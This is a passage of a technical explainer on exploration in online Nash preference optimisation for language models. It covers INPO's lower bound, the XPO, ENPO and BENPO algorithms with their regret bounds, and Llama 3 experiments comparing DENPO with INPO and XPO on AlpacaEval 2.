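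T counts updates made with exact win rates, not comparisons, as in the rate of Munos and colleagues. For one prompt with 1,000 responses, estimating every response's win rate against the current policy to within 0.05, with 95% probability, takes about 2.1 million comparisons by Hoeffding's inequality. Each update needs one set of these estimates, and an extragradient step needs two.

Zhou and colleagues allow for noise in the estimates. If the noise has variance at most σ², EGPO converges at the same rate, but only to within an error of order σ²/(ηβ²). The result still assumes that the learner has an estimate of bounded error for every response, but a learner that samples only from its own policy gets no information about a response until it draws that response.

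The difference is largest for a response that is good but rare. An exact update raises its probability immediately, and repeated updates soon make the response common. INPO has no signal to raise that probability until the response is sampled.

### Stuck at the reference policy

Nan and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Their game has one prompt and three responses:

- a always beats b;
- b always beats c;
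- a and c tie.

The reference policy samples a and c with probability e^(−1/(4β)) each and b otherwise, so it samples the best response to b extremely rarely when β is small.

INPO starts at the reference policy and draws pairs from it, nearly all of which consist of b and b. For such a pair, h is zero whatever the new policy is, so the loss is the same constant for every policy. The reference policy therefore minimises the loss, and the learner can return it unchanged. The proof assumes that ties are broken this way, but gradient training would also leave the policy unchanged because a constant loss has zero gradient. The next round begins from the same policy, with the same small chance of drawing a.

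Each comparison includes a or c with probability at most 4e^(−1/(4β)). So if INPO makes at most δ·e^(1/(4β))/4 comparisons in total, then with probability at least 1 − δ, none of them includes a or c.

| β | Reference probability of a | e^(1/(4β)) | Comparisons for an even chance of drawing a or c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.0025 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 4.7 × 10⁴² |

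The proof requires β to be at most about 0.09, so it doesn't cover the first row, where β is slightly larger. Exploration isn't a problem in that row anyway.

The reference policy is also poor in this game. A rival that always plays *a* wins almost every comparison. Its penalty is β times the logarithm of 1 over *a*'s reference probability, which is exactly 1/4 for every β. The rival's payoff is therefore about 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a tie, and the reference policy's duality gap is about 0.5. Nan and colleagues' proof guarantees a smaller gap, 2β times the KL divergence of the reference policy from the Nash policy, or about 0.09 at β = 0.01. This bound doesn't depend on how long INPO has run.

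This calculation also shows why small β makes exploration hard. The penalty for always playing a response with reference probability p is β·log(1/p). At β = 0.0025, a rival that always plays a response with reference probability e^(−100) incurs a penalty of only 0.25, so the learner has to account for responses that it would never sample by chance.

Such probabilities are ordinary for a complete answer from a language model. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a probability of about e^(−102). But it usually has many close variants, and training on one of them changes the probabilities of the others. The three responses in the game are unrelated, so learning about one gives no information about the other two. The lower bound rules out a general guarantee for INPO without an exponential factor, but it doesn't show that a typical language model will get stuck in this way.

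### The precedent with rewards

A similar failure occurs even without preference cycles. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) had already proved this for online DPO under Bradley-Terry preferences with only two responses. Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy and retrains on all the labels so far. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy produced in the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best regularised reward by at least 1/8. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and about 2.6 × 10²¹ at β = 0.0025.

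Their remedy, XPO, is one of the baselines in SE-POPO's experiments. It draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and adds to the DPO loss a positive constant times the sum of log π(y) over the responses drawn from the reference policy. Minimising this term shifts probability from responses that the reference policy already gives to other responses, as far as the preference labels allow.

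This amounts to optimism about the reward. DPO treats every policy as the best one for some reward function r, with

β·log(π(y)/ref(y)) = r(y) − V,

where V is the highest regularised value that any policy can reach under r. Average both sides over responses from the reference policy. If π gives those responses low probability, V must be well above their average reward. The extra term therefore favours reward functions under which a policy could do much better than the reference policy, and the next round tests whether one can.

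Xie and colleagues prove that XPO's sample complexity does not depend exponentially on 1/β, even if the reference policy has poor coverage. Their proof also covers responses built one token at a time. It shows that DPO's log-ratios implicitly approximate Q*, the best value still attainable after each token. This holds because the text so far and the chosen token determine the next state.

The argument depends on a fixed reward. In a preference game the value is always 1/2, so a learner can't be optimistic about V. Win rates against the current policy also change with every update, and a label from an earlier round compares a response with an opponent the learner no longer plays.

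XPO can also reuse its data because one side of each comparison always comes from the same reference policy. In a game, however, the learner's exploitability depends on which opponent is currently hardest to beat, and that opponent may rely on responses that no earlier policy gave. Nan and colleagues conclude that a simple bonus like XPO's is unlikely to be enough.

### Adding an adversarial explorer

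Their algorithm, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), keeps the mirror descent update but adds a second policy, the explorer. Like the enhancer of Ye and colleagues, the explorer supplies informative opponents, but ENPO chooses it without fitting a preference function. Round t has four steps:

1. Draw t new pairs, each with one response from the latest explorer and one from the main policy against which that explorer was chosen. Add them to a pool of all pairs so far.
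2. Estimate the win rate of every response in the pool against the current main policy, by comparing each with t fresh responses from that policy.
3. Update the main policy by minimising the sum of two terms. One is INPO's squared loss on the pairs in the pool, with differences in estimated win rates in place of single labels. The other rewards a high likelihood for t responses drawn from the current policy.
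4. Choose a new explorer.

The estimates in step 2 solve the problem of outdated labels. ENPO keeps old responses but measures them again against the new policy in every round, which requires many comparisons.

The squared loss constrains only ratios between responses in the pool, so a policy could match all of those ratios and still move most of its probability to responses outside the pool. The likelihood term prevents this by rewarding the likelihood of the current policy's own responses, which also keeps consecutive policies close. XPO's extra term has the opposite sign because it pushes probability away from responses the learner has already seen. Nan and colleagues call their combination "pessimistic exploitation + optimistic exploration".

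To choose the explorer, ENPO looks for an alternative policy π that the data can't yet tell apart from the new main policy, and for an opponent that would reveal the difference. For each response y, let g(y) be the log-ratio of the new main policy to π. ENPO maximises

(average of g under the current policy − average of g under the explorer)² / (λ + S)

over both the explorer and π. Here S adds up the squared differences in g between the two responses of each past pair, averaged within each round. The ratio resembles the one in the eluder dimension, with policies in place of preference functions. It is large when π agrees with the main policy on past pairs but disagrees on the explorer's responses.

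In the three-response game, S is zero for every alternative after rounds that produced only b. The policies in the class that differ most from the reference policy are those that often play a or c, so ENPO picks one of these as the explorer. ENPO can then compare a with b in the next round, without waiting for the reference policy to draw a by chance.

The guarantee rests on four main assumptions:

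- the policy class is finite and contains the regularised Nash policy;
- it also contains the exact mirror descent update of each of its members, except possibly those already very close to the Nash policy;
- for any two policies in the class, the log-ratio of their probabilities for a response is at most V/β, for a constant V;
- the learner can carry out every step exactly, including the search for the explorer.

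Under these assumptions, with high probability, ENPO's regret over T rounds is of order √(S_T·T)/β², up to logarithms and factors that depend on V. The coefficient S_T measures how often the learner's predictions can be wrong on new pairs of policies. It is at most of order C·log T, where C is the coverage coefficient of the best possible data distribution, so the reference policy's poor coverage of a doesn't matter. For three responses, C is at most 9. The bound is on the weaker regret, so the guarantee applies to the average of the policies or to the best one among the candidates.

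The number of rounds understates how much data the algorithm needs. In round t the pool contains t(t + 1) responses, and each takes t comparisons, for a total of about 26 million comparisons over 100 rounds and 251 billion over 1,000. Halving the bound on the average regret takes four times as many rounds, and therefore about 256 times as many comparisons. The sample complexity is therefore of order 1/ε⁸, compared with 1/ε² for algorithms that have a minimax oracle. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to reduce the batches but expect that better sampling could do so.

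The constants are also large. In the three-response game with β = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and the policy class from the lower bound, ENPO's bound on average regret takes more than 10¹⁷ rounds to fall below 1/4, the reference policy's suboptimality. INPO would probably draw response a within 10¹¹ comparisons. By a rough calculation, ENPO's guarantee is better than INPO's lower bound only when β is near 0.001 or smaller. The theorem therefore establishes how sample complexity grows as β shrinks, but it is of little use at moderate values of β.

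### Logarithmic regret with a minimax oracle

A second algorithm, Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO), gives up the direct policy update and gets a much stronger bound. It returns to an explicit preference function and makes one comparison per round:

1. Fit a preference function P̂ by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far.
2. Call the minimax oracle to get the regularised Nash policy under P̂.
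3. Draw a prompt and one response y from that policy.
4. Among all possible responses to the prompt, find the one whose win rate against y is most uncertain, and ask the oracle to compare the two.

The enhancer is a whole policy, chosen before anyone draws a response. BENPO chooses a single response after seeing y, and this finer search leads to the sharper result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gaps of its policies over T rounds sum to at most order

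d·log(T|𝒫|/δ)/β,

where d is the eluder dimension of the preference class in its summed form, which may itself grow like log T. This is the stronger kind of regret, and the bound contains no exponential in 1/β.

The main step of the proof compares two bounds on g, the suboptimality of the learner's policy π̂. Let D be the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in π̂ and those in the true best reply to it. Let E be the typical error of P̂ on a response from π̂, taking the opponent for which the error is largest. Since π̂ is a Nash policy under P̂, the best reply can gain only through errors in P̂, and these cancel where the two policies agree. Hence g ≤ E·D. The KL penalty makes the payoff curve downward around the best reply, so a policy at distance D from it loses at least βD²/2. Hence g ≥ βD²/2. Combining the two inequalities gives

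g ≤ 2E²/β.

The error is squared, as it was for greedy sampling. But BENPO queries the most uncertain opponent directly, so its proof doesn't require converting to the reference policy, the step that introduced the exponential factor for greedy sampling.

Suppose there are a million candidate preference functions, d is fixed at 10 and δ = 0.05. With the constants in the proof, reaching an average suboptimality of 0.05 takes about 94,000 comparisons at β = 1, one million at β = 0.1 and 11 million at β = 0.01. Nan and colleagues describe BENPO as the first algorithm for this problem to achieve logarithmic regret without an exponential factor for general function classes. They say an earlier algorithm achieved this only for linear classes.

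BENPO is as infeasible for language models as the algorithm of Ye and colleagues. The search in step 4 also ignores how likely a response is under the reference policy, so it could select meaningless strings for raters to judge because the preference model's training data contains nothing similar. Nan and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without a minimax oracle.

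### Experiments with Llama 3

For their experiments, Nan and colleagues simplified ENPO into Direct ENPO (DENPO). For each prompt, DENPO draws one candidate answer from the main policy, one from the explorer, and four comparison answers from the current main policy. It compares each candidate with all four, for eight comparisons in total, then trains the main policy on the squared loss plus the likelihood term.

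The explorer changes more in this version. DENPO replaces the search over alternative policies with a fixed choice, the previous main policy. For each pair of candidates, it marks as the winner the answer whose log-probability rose more in the last update, and trains the explorer on these labels with a DPO loss. With enough data, the explorer's probabilities become proportional to

previous policy · (new policy/previous policy)^(1/b),

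where b is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. At b = 1, this is just the new main policy. For smaller b, the explorer goes further in the direction in which the main policy has just moved. The formula no longer contains the record of past pairs, so this explorer doesn't specifically look for answers that the data cover poorly.

The experiments compared DENPO with INPO and XPO, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each method trained for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with three runs per setting. INPO and DENPO were tested with four step sizes. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length and judged by GPT-4o mini, with standard deviations across the three runs.

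| Step size η | β | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 1.3 |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 52.1 ± 2.6 | 52.6 ± 3.1 |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 46.3 ± 2.9 | 57.6 ± 2.9 |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 30.2 ± 2.4 | 58.3 ± 1.0 |

The starting model scored 34.8 and XPO scored 47.1. DENPO's best setting beat INPO's best setting, which was INPO's default, by 4.6 percentage points. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the difference was 2.1 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it was 4.3 points. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, were nearly the same.

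DENPO takes about twice as much computing time per round as INPO because it trains two policies, so the researchers continued one INPO run to six rounds, which used nearly as many GPU-hours as three rounds of DENPO. INPO's score peaked at 54.0 and had fallen to 45.6 by the sixth round, compared with 57.9 for DENPO. Over three rounds, DENPO also used fewer comparisons than INPO, 480,000 instead of 600,000. DENPO's advantage in the main results is therefore unlikely to come from more computing time or more comparisons.

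It is less clear that the advantage comes from exploration. In the lower bound, a learner that fails to explore stays at the reference policy, but INPO at the largest step size did worse than the model it started from, on all four measures and in every run. That looks more like unstable training than a failure to find good answers. DENPO's likelihood term, which keeps consecutive policies close, could prevent such instability without the explorer.

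The step sizes support the same conclusion. ENPO's theorem sets η to about 2β, or 0.005 at β = 0.0025, while the smallest step size in the experiments was 133. Under INPO's loss, the target for the log-ratio between winner and loser is η/2, or 67 at the default setting and 533 at the largest step size. One pass over the data at a low learning rate won't reach these targets, but the targets make the gradients large, and INPO has no separate term to limit how much the policy changes.

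The researchers also changed the step size and β together. Only the first two rows of the table have the same β, and doubling the step size between them made no clear difference to either method. The large changes appear in the last two rows, where β also fell, so the experiments can't separate the effect of larger steps from the effect of a weaker penalty. DENPO and INPO also differ in how they select and label pairs. INPO picks answers by tournament and keeps only the 70% of pairs with the largest score differences, while DENPO trains on all prompts. Running DENPO once without the explorer and once without the likelihood term would show which change matters.

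All the training labels came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that gives each answer a single score, so the preferences had no cycles. The experiments therefore did not test whether DENPO finds a policy that is hard to beat when preferences are cyclic.
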